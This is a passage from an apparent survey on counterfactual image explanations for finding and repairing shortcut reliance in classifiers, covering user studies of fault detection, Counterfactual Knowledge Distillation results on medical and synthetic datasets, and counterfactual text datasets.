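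Ilanchezian and colleagues mentioned auditing only as a possible use of their method, but one of its failures may point to a flaw in the classifier. They also altered cross-sectional scans of the retina. When the target class was "healthy", the method filled in the holes that the disease had made but left the retina abnormally thick. The classifier still labelled these scans healthy. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness, or that the generator may be poor at changing thickness. Testing the classifier on scans that differ only in thickness would help to decide between these explanations.

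### Comparing the evidence

The four studies relied on different safeguards:

| Study | Who interpreted the changes | Blinding | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | two dermatologists, at first in their own words | classifier and direction of the change hidden | colour shifts without a generator |
| Žigutytė and colleagues | pathologists, mostly with a checklist | in the realism test | three other classifiers, and the split into stain and structure |
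| Lang and colleagues | a mixed panel, by discussion | none reported | known signs of disease, and predictions of sex and age |
| Ilanchezian and colleagues | ophthalmologists, who graded the disease | real and generated images mixed | comparison with grades for real images |

Experts make a finding understandable by naming the feature that changed, and blinding them keeps their expectations from influencing what they name. But something else that changed along with that feature may have moved the classifier's score. To rule this out, an auditor has to change the feature by other means, as Weng and colleagues did when they used a separate classifier to add and remove pacemakers. By this standard, the best-supported fault in these four studies is the skin-cancer classifiers' response to colour. The evidence on grooves, hair and brown spots comes from the same careful annotation, but no separate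 edit has confirmed it.

The eyeliner finding would be easy to test by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner, minutes apart. Their haemoglobin would hardly change in that time, so comparing the predictions would show how much eyeliner alone affects them.

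## Whether people can find faults with these examples

In the medical audits, dermatologists and pathologists named the changes they saw, but nobody had planted a fault, so nobody knows what they overlooked. Measuring that requires a classifier whose fault the researchers know and the participants don't. Studies of how people use explanations have tested three different things:

- realism: people take the altered images for real ones
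- prediction: people who have seen the explanations can better predict the classifier's decisions
- detection: people find a fault that nobody has told them about

Debugging requires people to detect faults, and they can fail to do so even if they find the counterfactual examples realistic and can predict the classifier's decisions. Suppose a smile classifier uses only a copyright tag, which matches the smile in 98 per cent of the training pictures, and somebody who studies its counterfactual examples notices only the mouths. They may find every picture realistic. They will also predict the classifier's decisions well, because the theory "it looks for smiles" is right 98 per cent of the time on pictures like these, but they will have missed that the classifier relies on the tag.

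### Predicting the diagnosis of a chest X-ray

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested how well 118 people could predict a classifier's output. Only eight of them had experience in health care. The classifier labelled chest X-rays as healthy or as showing pneumonia. Each participant saw either counterfactual images or heatmaps from one of two standard methods, LIME and LRP. A slider gradually turned the original X-ray into the counterfactual image or faded in the heatmap.

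For each of 12 X-rays, the participants gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's. The classifier was wrong about six of them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also balances correct and incorrect predictions, because otherwise people can do well just by guessing the true label.

The group with counterfactual images predicted the classifier's answers about 1.5 standard deviations better than either heatmap group. But the participants could look at the counterfactual image while they predicted, and the direction of the change reveals the answer. If the lungs clear up as the slider moves, the classifier must have answered "pneumonia". Someone could get this right without knowing how the classifier would treat the next X-ray. The study also had no group without an explanation.

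Mertes and colleagues then asked participants what the classifier based its decisions on, which is a better test of understanding. The counterfactual group more often gave the right answer, cloudiness in the lungs, but its lead was smaller, at 0.85 standard deviations over LRP and 0.66 over LIME. Because cloudiness is a legitimate sign of pneumonia, the study shows that lay people can learn a valid feature from counterfactual images, but not whether they would notice an invalid one.

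*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 people trained on five images and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones. Uninformative explanations made them worse at this than having no explanation.

### A planted bias and a plain grid of pictures

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, came closer to testing whether people can find faults. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The animals differ in how far out one pair of legs sits. In some pictures the legs are in between, and there the animal's colour gives a clue, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the position of the legs. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

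Their classifier was an invertible network, which turns a picture x into a list of features z = φ(x) without losing anything, so that φ⁻¹ recovers the picture exactly. The score is linear in the features, f(x) = w·z + b, and a counterfactual example is

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

A step of size α changes the score by α‖w‖². Mirror-CFE, described earlier, also moves the features along w, but it has to train a decoder to turn the result into an image. Here the classifier supplies the decoder, so no separate generator can introduce other changes.

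Participants in the comparison condition, which was deliberately simple, saw 50 ordinary pictures in a grid of five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy". A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, which are sets of example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted. The participants were lay people with a degree, who watched short training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Sixt and colleagues removed careless or confused answers, which left 192 of the 240 people who completed the study. Each participant judged whether five attributes were relevant to the classifier.

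The table shows the percentage of correct judgements. The "flips" column shows the percentage of cases in which the classifier's decision changed when the researchers changed only that attribute.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Flips | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 41.7 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour of the animal | yes | 7.1 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
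| Shape of the blocks | yes | 3.9 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Colour of the background | no | 2.6 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 3.5 to 3.6 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The counterfactual images did not do significantly better than the grid overall, but they helped with two attributes and hurt with a third. Everyone who saw them recognised that the position of the legs mattered. More people also noticed that the animal's colour mattered, the bias that people had found hard to spot in an earlier test of the grid. However, more people wrongly decided that the background mattered. All three differences were statistically significant, though Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons.

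The difference between relevant and irrelevant features was also small. Changing the shape flipped only slightly more decisions than changing the posture. Sixt and colleagues counted shape as relevant because changing it moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing posture moved it either way.

The questions listed all five attributes, so nobody had to think of the animal's colour unprompted, but an auditor of a real classifier has no such list. Still, this is the most useful of these studies for debugging, because it measures what counterfactual examples add beyond looking at the classifier's outputs. A sorted grid takes almost no work to make, so an auditor should look at one before making any counterfactual examples.

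### Approving or rejecting a faulty classifier

Two studies led by Julius Adebayo gave people the more realistic task of deciding whether a classifier was fit for use, though neither tested counterfactual examples. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the classifier's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier.

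For a classifier that relied on the background, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. Most testers said the heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Testers rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A shortcut is hard to catch from predictions because a classifier that uses one is usually right on ordinary pictures.

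In the follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious features but not the other. Participants saw a heatmap, scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation.

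People who had not been warned gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation. The median fell to 3 with each kind of explanation, which was not low enough to count as rejecting the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only the group shown concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

Ratings like these may understate how many people found the fault. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues saw participants call a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers instead asked people which features matter, which avoids this problem.

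Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by calculation. Heatmaps often marked a hospital tag that the classifier ignored. Both heatmaps and concept scores were poor at revealing a classifier's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may expose unknown shortcuts. It scores how well an explanation method can do this, but people may still miss what an explanation contains.

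Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual example can show a feature that the original lacks, such as a hospital tag. These two studies can't show whether someone who hadn't been warned would recognise the tag as the reason for the new decision.

### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a larger test with a related kind of image. Instead of altering one photograph as little as possible, most of the methods they tested synthesise a feature that pushes pictures towards a chosen class. The researchers planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier:

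- four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier answer "bullfrog"
- four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain
- four were everyday objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada"

They then used nine methods to make pictures that might reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, and another 100 tried with the pictures from all nine methods together. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Even with the best single methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, and no method successfully revealed the styles. People did slightly better with all nine methods combined than with the best one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

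The test conditions were generous, because the right answer was always among the options and the patches affected the classifier far more than most natural shortcuts do. Each patch changed the classifier's answer in at least 92 per cent of the pictures. Casper and colleagues expect real debugging to be harder. Heatmaps did no better, as most of the 16 methods tested struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did, even though the pictures they were given already contained it.

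### How readers go wrong

People tend to see the feature they expect. In a pilot with ten people, Mertes and colleagues found that participants often projected their own reasoning onto the classifier, so the main study first asked each person for their own diagnosis. Auditors can take the same precaution by writing down what they would look for before they open the first pair of images.

Faint changes and changes that affect the whole picture are easy to miss. The clearest evidence is people's failure to find Casper and colleagues' style triggers, although poor pictures may explain this as much as people's poor reading of them. Delzer and Bender therefore want every change to be noticeable to a person, and ideally only one concept to change in each counterfactual example. Mertes and colleagues deliberately made their changes strong enough that the classifier gave the opposite diagnosis with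 high confidence. They expect this to suit beginners, but warn that experts may find the result exaggerated.

Some people miss a bias because they expect a rule without exceptions. One participant in the study by Sixt and colleagues saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour couldn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Those who looked for tendencies coped better with the exceptions. A shortcut is usually a tendency, so a few pictures that don't fit it don't rule it out.

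People can also make the opposite mistake and find meaning in a change that has no consistent effect. In the counterfactual images of Sixt and colleagues, the background changed slightly. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this, 12 took it as a sign that the background was relevant, while nine judged the change too small to matter. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate each attribute from an image, and found that the background shifted by 0.045 on average and the position of the legs by 0.662. An auditor can measure changes in the same way, but even a small change can matter if the classifier is very sensitive to it. The auditor can settle whether the background matters by altering it alone. In this study, doing so flipped few decisions and moved the score in no consistent direction.

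None of these studies directly tested whether people mistake a realistic image for a faithful one. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. In the X-ray study, the LIME group made much worse predictions than the counterfactual group, but its trust in the classifier was not significantly lower.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 lay people tell melanomas from harmless moles with the help of a classifier that was right about 10 of every 12 images. When the classifier was wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points if they saw only its answer and confidence, and by 21.1 points if they also read an explanation written by a language model. One such explanation cited the asymmetry of an unusual but harmless mole as evidence for the wrong answer, "melanoma". The paper also studied 153 primary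 care physicians, who were misled less by such errors even though their task was harder.

These people were making diagnoses, not looking for faults in a classifier, and they saw no counterfactual images. But a realistic image could persuade people in the same way as fluent text. The result supports having specialists examine medical counterfactual examples, though knowing about skin disease doesn't help anyone detect invisible noise.

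### Replacing the reader with a simulated user

Because people are slow and inconsistent, some researchers replace them with a program whose labels they treat as correct. This is typically a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation, and it is used to check whether the true class of each counterfactual example has changed. If the classifier has switched to "smiling" but the second network still classifies the face as not smiling, the classifier has made a mistake.

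A simulated user can judge thousands of pictures and gives the same answers every time. Bender and colleagues add that people may prefer explanations that match their expectations. They therefore rank methods by how much the simulated user's feedback improves the classifier.

The objection to using a simulated user is that it never misreads a picture. On harder tasks, ACE often produced images that were hard to tell from the originals, and Bender and colleagues warn that these could mislead a person. The second network would correctly classify such an image as still belonging to its original class, so the method would get credit for a picture that teaches a person nothing.

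The simulated user's task is also easier than an auditor's. It reports whether the true class has changed, but not what changed instead, so it never has to name the tag. It also needs data without the spurious correlation, and a developer who had such data could test the classifier on it directly and see the drop in accuracy without any counterfactual examples.

Bender and colleagues compared the two kinds of reader on the Square images. They had a person, a network with the ground truth and a program that knew where the square was each judge the same kind of image pairs, then retrained the classifier on the judgements. All three improved the classifier, the network most. Random judgements reduced its performance to chance, so the improvement came from the feedback itself. But a grey background that turns black is hard to misread, so the result may not carry over to faces or tissue.

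Sixt and colleagues estimate that repeating both of their studies with people would cost about £2,500. That is affordable as a final check on a method, but not for every round of its development.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) suggests testing explanations with programs before testing them with people. It trains programs on the same examples that people would see, has them do the same task, and uses their scores to pick out promising explanations. If a program can't learn the answer from an explanation, the information may well be missing, and there is little point in recruiting people. Explanations that a program can learn from still have to be tested with people.

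### Vision-language models as readers

A vision-language model could describe what changed in a pair of images without access to the ground truth, but *EditInspector*, mentioned earlier, found that leading models were poor at judging edits. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) suggests a reason. In it, five models answered simple yes-or-no questions about pictures of familiar subjects, some of them altered. For example, a model asked whether a puma has four legs should answer "yes" for a normal puma and "no" for one with a fifth leg. All five models were right about every original picture, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 25 per cent.

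This is an extreme form of the human error of seeing the feature one expects. A model that overlooks a fifth leg might also overlook a faded watermark. However, each question was about a single picture, and comparing an original with its altered copy may be easier. Newer models may also do better. Casper and colleagues also gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, which did worse than people.

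*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that can retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures that a classifier scores highest, have a model describe them, alter images and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. If the agent wrongly suspects that the classifier relies on a watermark, removing the watermark should have little effect on the confidence, and the agent can revise its guess. An agent can still fail to think of the right feature, so it needs to be tested, like a human auditor, on classifiers with planted faults that it has not been told about.

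## Using counterfactual images to repair a classifier

If a counterfactual example shows why a classifier goes wrong, a developer should be able to use it to correct the classifier. For instance, the smile classifier that relies on a copyright tag labels some smiling faces "not smiling" once the tag has faded. Retraining it on those pictures, correctly labeled "smiling", should make it more accurate on real smiling faces with a faint tag. If hidden noise had caused the label changes and the classifier had never used the tag, retraining would hardly change its accuracy on those faces.

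Repairing a classifier tests a diagnosis without anyone having to judge whether an explanation is convincing. But retraining may fail even when the diagnosis is right, and accuracy may rise even when it is wrong, simply because the classifier was trained on more images or because the labels came from someone who knew the task better.

### One round of Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method behind most of the evidence, CFKD for short. It needs a teacher, which can be a person or a program, to judge the altered pictures. One round has six steps:

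1. Make counterfactual examples from the training images, with the other class as the target class.
2. Show the teacher each original with its altered copy, and ask whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. Label the copy with the target class if it has, and with the original's class if it hasn't.
4. Add the copy to the training data.
5. Retrain the classifier.
6. Make new counterfactual examples from the validation images, and record the share that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

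For example, the classifier labels a portrait of a smiling woman with a solid copyright tag "smiling", so the target class is "not smiling". The search returns a copy with a faded tag and the same smile, which the classifier labels "not smiling". The teacher sees that the woman is still smiling, so the copy is a "false counterfactual" and goes into the training data with the label "smiling".

In the small training set described earlier, only 8 of the 400 smiling faces had a faint tag, and only 8 of the 400 unsmiling faces had a solid one. If half of the other 392 pictures in each class yield one false counterfactual each, adding these to the training set increases each rare group from 8 pictures to 204. A classifier that used only the tag would then get 66 per cent of the training set right, down from 98 per cent, so retraining pushes the classifier towards using the mouth.

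Because the teacher never has to name the tag, a developer may repair the classifier without learning what was wrong with it.

If the search had straightened the woman's mouth, the copy would have been a "true counterfactual". The published descriptions differ on whether to train on these. The 2023 description adds them to the training data, labelled with the target class, in both its text and its pseudocode. In October 2025, Bender and colleagues still wrote that both true and false counterfactuals are added, but their pseudocode adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender discard the true ones, arguing that they usually fall in groups that are already large. The classifier and the teacher also agree about these pictures, so the pictures reveal no error.

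The search continues past the decision boundary, because adding pictures that lie right on the boundary would hardly move it. In the 2023 experiments, the search stopped when the classifier gave the target class a probability of 0.8.

After several rounds, the developer has to choose the best version of the classifier. Validation accuracy would favour the wrong one. A classifier that uses only the tag gets 98 per cent of the validation images right, while a repaired one that recognises 90 per cent of smiles, whatever the tag looks like, gets only 90 per cent. CFKD instead uses the share recorded in the last step:

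feedback accuracy = counterfactual examples the teacher accepts / all counterfactual examples made from validation images

In a 2023 test with a hair-colour classifier, feedback accuracy rose with accuracy on balanced test images, while validation accuracy fell. However, feedback accuracy can miss a shortcut if the search can't change it. If a classifier uses both the mouth and the tag but the search can't alter the tag, every successful example will show a changed mouth, so feedback accuracy will be perfect even though the classifier still uses the tag.

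### A shortcut in images of rat ovaries

The idea for CFKD came from a practical task. To find out whether a chemical harms the fertility of rats' female offspring, toxicologists examine microscope images of the ovaries and count the follicles, the small structures in which egg cells develop. A primordial follicle has one layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a growing follicle has at least two. Counting by hand is slow, and an industrial partner gave Bender and colleagues a trained detector that did very well on test images.

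Heatmaps gave no sign that the detector used the cell layers and didn't show what it used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on pictures of single follicles and made counterfactual examples for it. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the search enlarged the follicle without adding cells, which suggested that the classifier relied on size.

Growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, but size doesn't define the stage. The dataset used in 2025 has 1,507 images: 776 small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones. Sorting by size alone classifies 82 per cent of them correctly but misclassifies every image in the last two groups. If a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage, a classifier that relied on size could miscount them.

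Nobody had planted this shortcut, which makes the follicles a more realistic test than the Square images or the tagged faces.

### Accuracy in each group

Overall accuracy hides such failures, so Bender and colleagues split the test images into four groups by class and by spurious feature. If A₁ to A₄ are the accuracies in the four groups, then

average group accuracy = ¼ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)

A classifier that sorts follicles by size would score 50 per cent on this measure, because it gets two of the four groups entirely right and the other two entirely wrong. Its worst group accuracy, the lowest of the four, would be zero.

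They compared CFKD with five other methods:

- DiffAug adds pictures redrawn by the same diffusion model, without guidance from the classifier.
- GroupDRO gives more weight in training to groups with larger errors.
- DFR retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that represents the spurious feature, and removes it.
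- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction and penalises the network for responding to it.

The table shows the average group accuracy in per cent. Each dataset except the follicles had 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between the spurious feature and the label, so the feature matched the label in 98 per cent of the images in each class. The spurious feature was the person's sex for blond hair and the hospital for the tissue images from Camelyon17.

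| Images | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | DFR | GroupDRO | DiffAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Tagged faces | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 63.1 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Tissue | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 65.9 |

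CFKD came first on every dataset except the tissue images, where RR-ClArC did better. In the DiffAug column, which serves as a control, redrawn pictures alone helped somewhat with the tagged faces and hardly at all elsewhere, so most of CFKD's improvement didn't come from having more pictures.

The previous section's comparison of teachers on the Square images is another control, since a person's judgements improved the classifier while random ones ruined it. That test used a single round of CFKD and a weaker correlation of 0.6, so the classifier had more exceptions to learn from than in the table.

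The counterfactual examples also changed. Before the repair, the search altered the background, the tag or the follicle's size, but in the published examples from after the repair, it altered the square, the mouth or the inner granulosa cells. Together with the higher accuracy, this is good evidence that the original diagnosis was right.

CFKD still worked when every training image followed the pattern, leaving the rare groups empty, because its search produced the missing images. DFR and RR-ClArC can't be used in that case. The improvement was smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a large pretrained pathology network. With UNI's weights fixed, average group accuracy on the tissue images rose from 70.6 to 75.2 per cent.

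### Changing the search method

All these results used counterfactual examples made with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). When Bender and colleagues used DiME instead, the repair lowered the classifier's average group accuracy on the tissue images from 55.3 to 48.4 per cent. With ACE, the accuracy did not change.

A search method can fail here if it only adds faint noise, because the new pictures then look like the originals and add little. It can also fail if it alters both the tag and the mouth. A smiling face with a solid tag then becomes an unsmiling face with a faint tag, which belongs to the other common group, so the rare groups stay small.

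In the June 2025 paper that introduced SCE, Bender and colleagues measured the benefit of a repair as its gain, the share of the classifier's errors that it removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

Both accuracies come from test images without the planted correlation. For example, a rise from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent removes 43.4 of the 48.9 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 89 per cent. A negative gain means the classifier got worse. In June, the gains ranged from −3.8 per cent for DiME on the tissue images to 93.4 per cent for SCE on the Square images.

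Each cell below gives the gain reported in June, followed by the gain calculated from the October accuracies, both in per cent.

| Search method | Square | Tagged faces | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 37.8 / 57.6 | 7.0 / 0.0 |
| DiME | 9.3 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 22.0 | −3.8 / −15.4 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 / 75.7 | 8.3 / 18.9 | 16.3 / −10.1 |
| SCE | 93.4 / 88.8 | 69.6 / 58.0 | 22.0 / 52.3 |

SCE had the highest gain in every column in both June and October, although ACE nearly matched it on the tagged faces in October. The other figures are unstable. FastDiME slightly harmed the classifier on the Square images in June but came close to SCE in October. The June classifiers started from pretrained weights and the October ones from random weights, but swings this large still make a single result weak evidence about a search method.

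They also show that a failed repair doesn't refute a diagnosis. The tissue classifier did rely on the hospital, and retraining with SCE's examples corrected much of this. A developer who had tried only DiME might have concluded that the stain was irrelevant.

### A wider comparison of repair methods

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with the same alternatives, except DiffAug, in nine settings. These were the same five image collections, plus a version of four of them in which only one class had a rare group. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six settings and the second highest in two.

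Both researchers also co-wrote the October 2025 paper, and Bender devised CFKD with colleagues. The two papers report identical CFKD scores on the five datasets they share, so the study adds new settings but doesn't independently replicate the earlier results.

Some of its details weaken the earlier claims. The follicle classifier scored 72.5 per cent before repair, not 65.9, which reduces CFKD's improvement from 18 points to 11.4. DFR reached 82.7 per cent on the follicles, close to CFKD's 83.9. The test set holds only about 150 images, and the smallest group probably has about a dozen, so one image in that group can move the average by two points. On the tissue images with two rare groups, worst-group accuracy was 45.9 per cent after CFKD and 68.7 per cent after RR-ClArC.

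CFKD failed on the tissue images with one rare group. The average stayed at 75.4 per cent, while the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender looked through the counterfactual examples and found nothing obviously wrong. They concede that they couldn't judge such pictures without a pathologist's knowledge, so they had no clear idea what to adjust.

A shortage of validation data hurt the other methods. Apart from the follicles, each rare group had only two validation images. A classifier that correctly classifies 40 per cent of such a group has a 16 per cent chance of getting both images right and appearing perfect. Anyone who tries many settings and keeps the best will therefore often keep one that scored well by luck.

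P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings to choose, such as which layer of the network to correct, and this hurt them most. In one of the blond-hair experiments, correcting the first layer worked best on the validation images, but correcting the sixth worked best on the test images. CFKD partly avoids this problem because it chooses by feedback accuracy and makes extra examples from the validation images too. Some of its lead may therefore exist because its rivals are hard to tune, although a developer with little data would face the same difficulty.

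The rival methods also need to know which group each image belongs to. Delzer and Bender first supplied the correct groups, then tried to find them with SpRAy, a program that clusters images by their heatmaps. On the tagged faces, only 20 per cent of the images they assigned to one rare group this way belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7 to 57.0 per cent. For blond hair, SpRAy gave no usable groups.

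These results all come from two-class tasks with one known spurious feature and a single network design. CFKD also required the most computation of the methods, even though Delzer and Bender ran it for only one round.

### Faster repairs with DiDAE

Delzer and Bender made four counterfactual examples per image. At SCE's speed of about 50 seconds per example, doing this for 1,000 images would take 55 hours. In January 2026, Bender and Morik's *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* combined CFKD with DiDAE, which edits a photograph's CLIP numbers along one direction at a time. DiDAE made about 12 faces a second, so the same job would take less than six minutes.

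DiDAE is fast because it doesn't search step by step with gradients. It first fits a linear approximation of the classifier, with weights w, to the list of numbers z that describes the image. If v is the direction for one feature, such as blondness, the edit is

z′ = z − 2 · (w·z) / (w·v) · v

The approximate score changes from w·z to −w·z, which puts the image equally far on the other side of the decision boundary. If the classifier barely responds to the feature, w·v is close to zero, so the step becomes very long and the edited image can fall outside the range of real images.

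DiDAE's repairs were slightly less effective than SCE's. For an ordinary network, the gain was 82.6 per cent on the Square images, compared with 88.8 for SCE, and 20.4 per cent on blond hair, compared with 23.4. DiDAE also had an advantage in the Square test, because Bender and Morik replaced CLIP with a network trained to predict the four true properties of each picture.

DiDAE can also correct simple classifiers that use CLIP embeddings directly, which SCE can't. Retraining one such classifier, which detects blond hair, raised its average group accuracy from 55.0 to 72.3 per cent. Deleting the direction for the spurious feature instead raised it to only 66.8 per cent, perhaps because CLIP stores the same information in several directions.

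The fixed directions also save the teacher work. With 40 directions, five classifiers and 100 pictures for each combination, a teacher who judged every picture would make 20,000 judgements. With DiDAE, the teacher can judge each direction once, by looking at a cluster of pictures, and make only 40. This is safe only if a direction produces the same change in every picture, and DiDAE's directions don't always do that.

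### When the teacher already knows the answer

Most of these accuracy figures come from experiments that used an oracle as the teacher, meaning a network trained on data without the shortcut. Bender and colleagues conceded in 2023 that an oracle doesn't suit real applications, because a developer who had such data should train the classifier on it directly.

The oracle also complicates the comparison with other methods. Unlike CFKD, GroupDRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods were given the correct groups, but CFKD used the judgements of a network trained on images that the other methods did not have. CFKD improved even classifiers trained on data with no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues suggest that it removed other, unknown shortcuts. The oracle may also have made the classifiers better at the task in general, in which case part of the improvement on data with a planted correlation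 did not come from correcting the planted fault. A fairer test would use the oracle's training images with every method.

A partial reply to this objection is that the oracle is meant to stand in for human knowledge, and a person doesn't need a special dataset to know whether somebody is smiling. If people can do the oracle's job, developers can use CFKD without an oracle.

The evidence that people can act as teachers is encouraging but thin. Besides reporting a single round on the Square images, the 2023 paper compared teachers for a hair-colour classifier trained on photographs in which brightness correlated perfectly with the label. A human teacher gave results similar to the oracle's. So did a quicker procedure in which a program mapped the counterfactual examples by type of change and a person drew boxes around the clusters showing invalid changes.

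For the follicles, a human teacher judged 100 counterfactual examples in each of three rounds. Before this feedback, the search had changed the size of a follicle. Afterwards, it tried to turn growing follicles into primordial ones by removing granulosa cells. Bender and colleagues had no follicle images without the size pattern at the time, so they could show the new pictures but not measure the improvement.

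Squares and hair are easy to judge, but a teacher would need a pathologist's training to judge the tissue images, on which CFKD failed in one setting. Making four examples for each of 1,000 images would also require 4,000 judgements a round, which would take more than five hours at five seconds each. A more demanding test would have pathologists teach the classifier and then measure its accuracy on slides from hospitals not represented in its training data.

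## Counterfactual examples for text, reward models and other data

Anyone who can read can judge an altered sentence, whereas judging an altered tissue image takes a pathologist. A changed word is visible and has a meaning, so text has no direct equivalent of the invisible noise that spoils many searches for counterfactual images. However, a program can't move from one sentence to another in tiny steps, and changing a single word can change the true class.

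The first difficulty is that words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A network converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient shows how to shift those numbers to raise the target class's score. But a slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't match any word. For example, no word lies a hundredth of the way from "dull" to "lively". The gradient can therefore show which words matter, but the replacements have to come from another source.

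A small edit to a text can change its correct label. Deleting "never" from "the plot is never dull" turns praise for a film into a complaint, so a sound classifier should change its answer. Many tests on text therefore look for cases where the classifier should change its answer but doesn't, which is the reverse of the failure in adversarial examples.

### Rewriting the test by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit about 2,400 film reviews to reverse their verdicts. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene from one of "the worst ever" to one of "the wildest ever", and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took roughly five minutes.

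The researchers then trained classifiers on original reviews and tested them on both versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier using word frequencies | 1,707 | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, a network that reads words in order | 1,707 | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| BERT, a pretrained language network | 1,707 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
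| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The linear classifier's weights help explain its collapse. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers left such words alone because a film's genre doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked it, so a horror film's review still contained "horror" after they changed it from negative to positive.

The drop was larger on natural language inference, where the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, a sentence that places some students in a lecture hall entails "Students are indoors" and contradicts "Students are on the soccer field". A version of BERT trained on 500,000 such pairs scored 90.4 per cent on the original pairs, but 54.3 per cent after workers rewrote the first sentence to change the correct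 answer.

A network can score well without doing the task. One that never saw the first sentence of each pair still got 69 per cent of the original pairs right, because the wording of the second sentence often indicated the answer. On the pairs with a rewritten first sentence it got 15.4 per cent right, well below the third expected from guessing, because the same wording now indicated the wrong answer.

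These drops may partly reflect the workers' writing style. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the linear classifier on revised reviews instead, it scored 91.2 per cent on other revised reviews and 58.3 per cent on originals. BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time. The revised reviews evidently have regularities of their own, much as generated images do.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, write the edits. A contrast set is a test example and a few close variants, most of which have a different correct answer. The experts did not look at a classifier's predictions while writing, so that they wouldn't tailor the edits to one classifier's weaknesses. For many tasks, one person could write a thousand variants in about a week.

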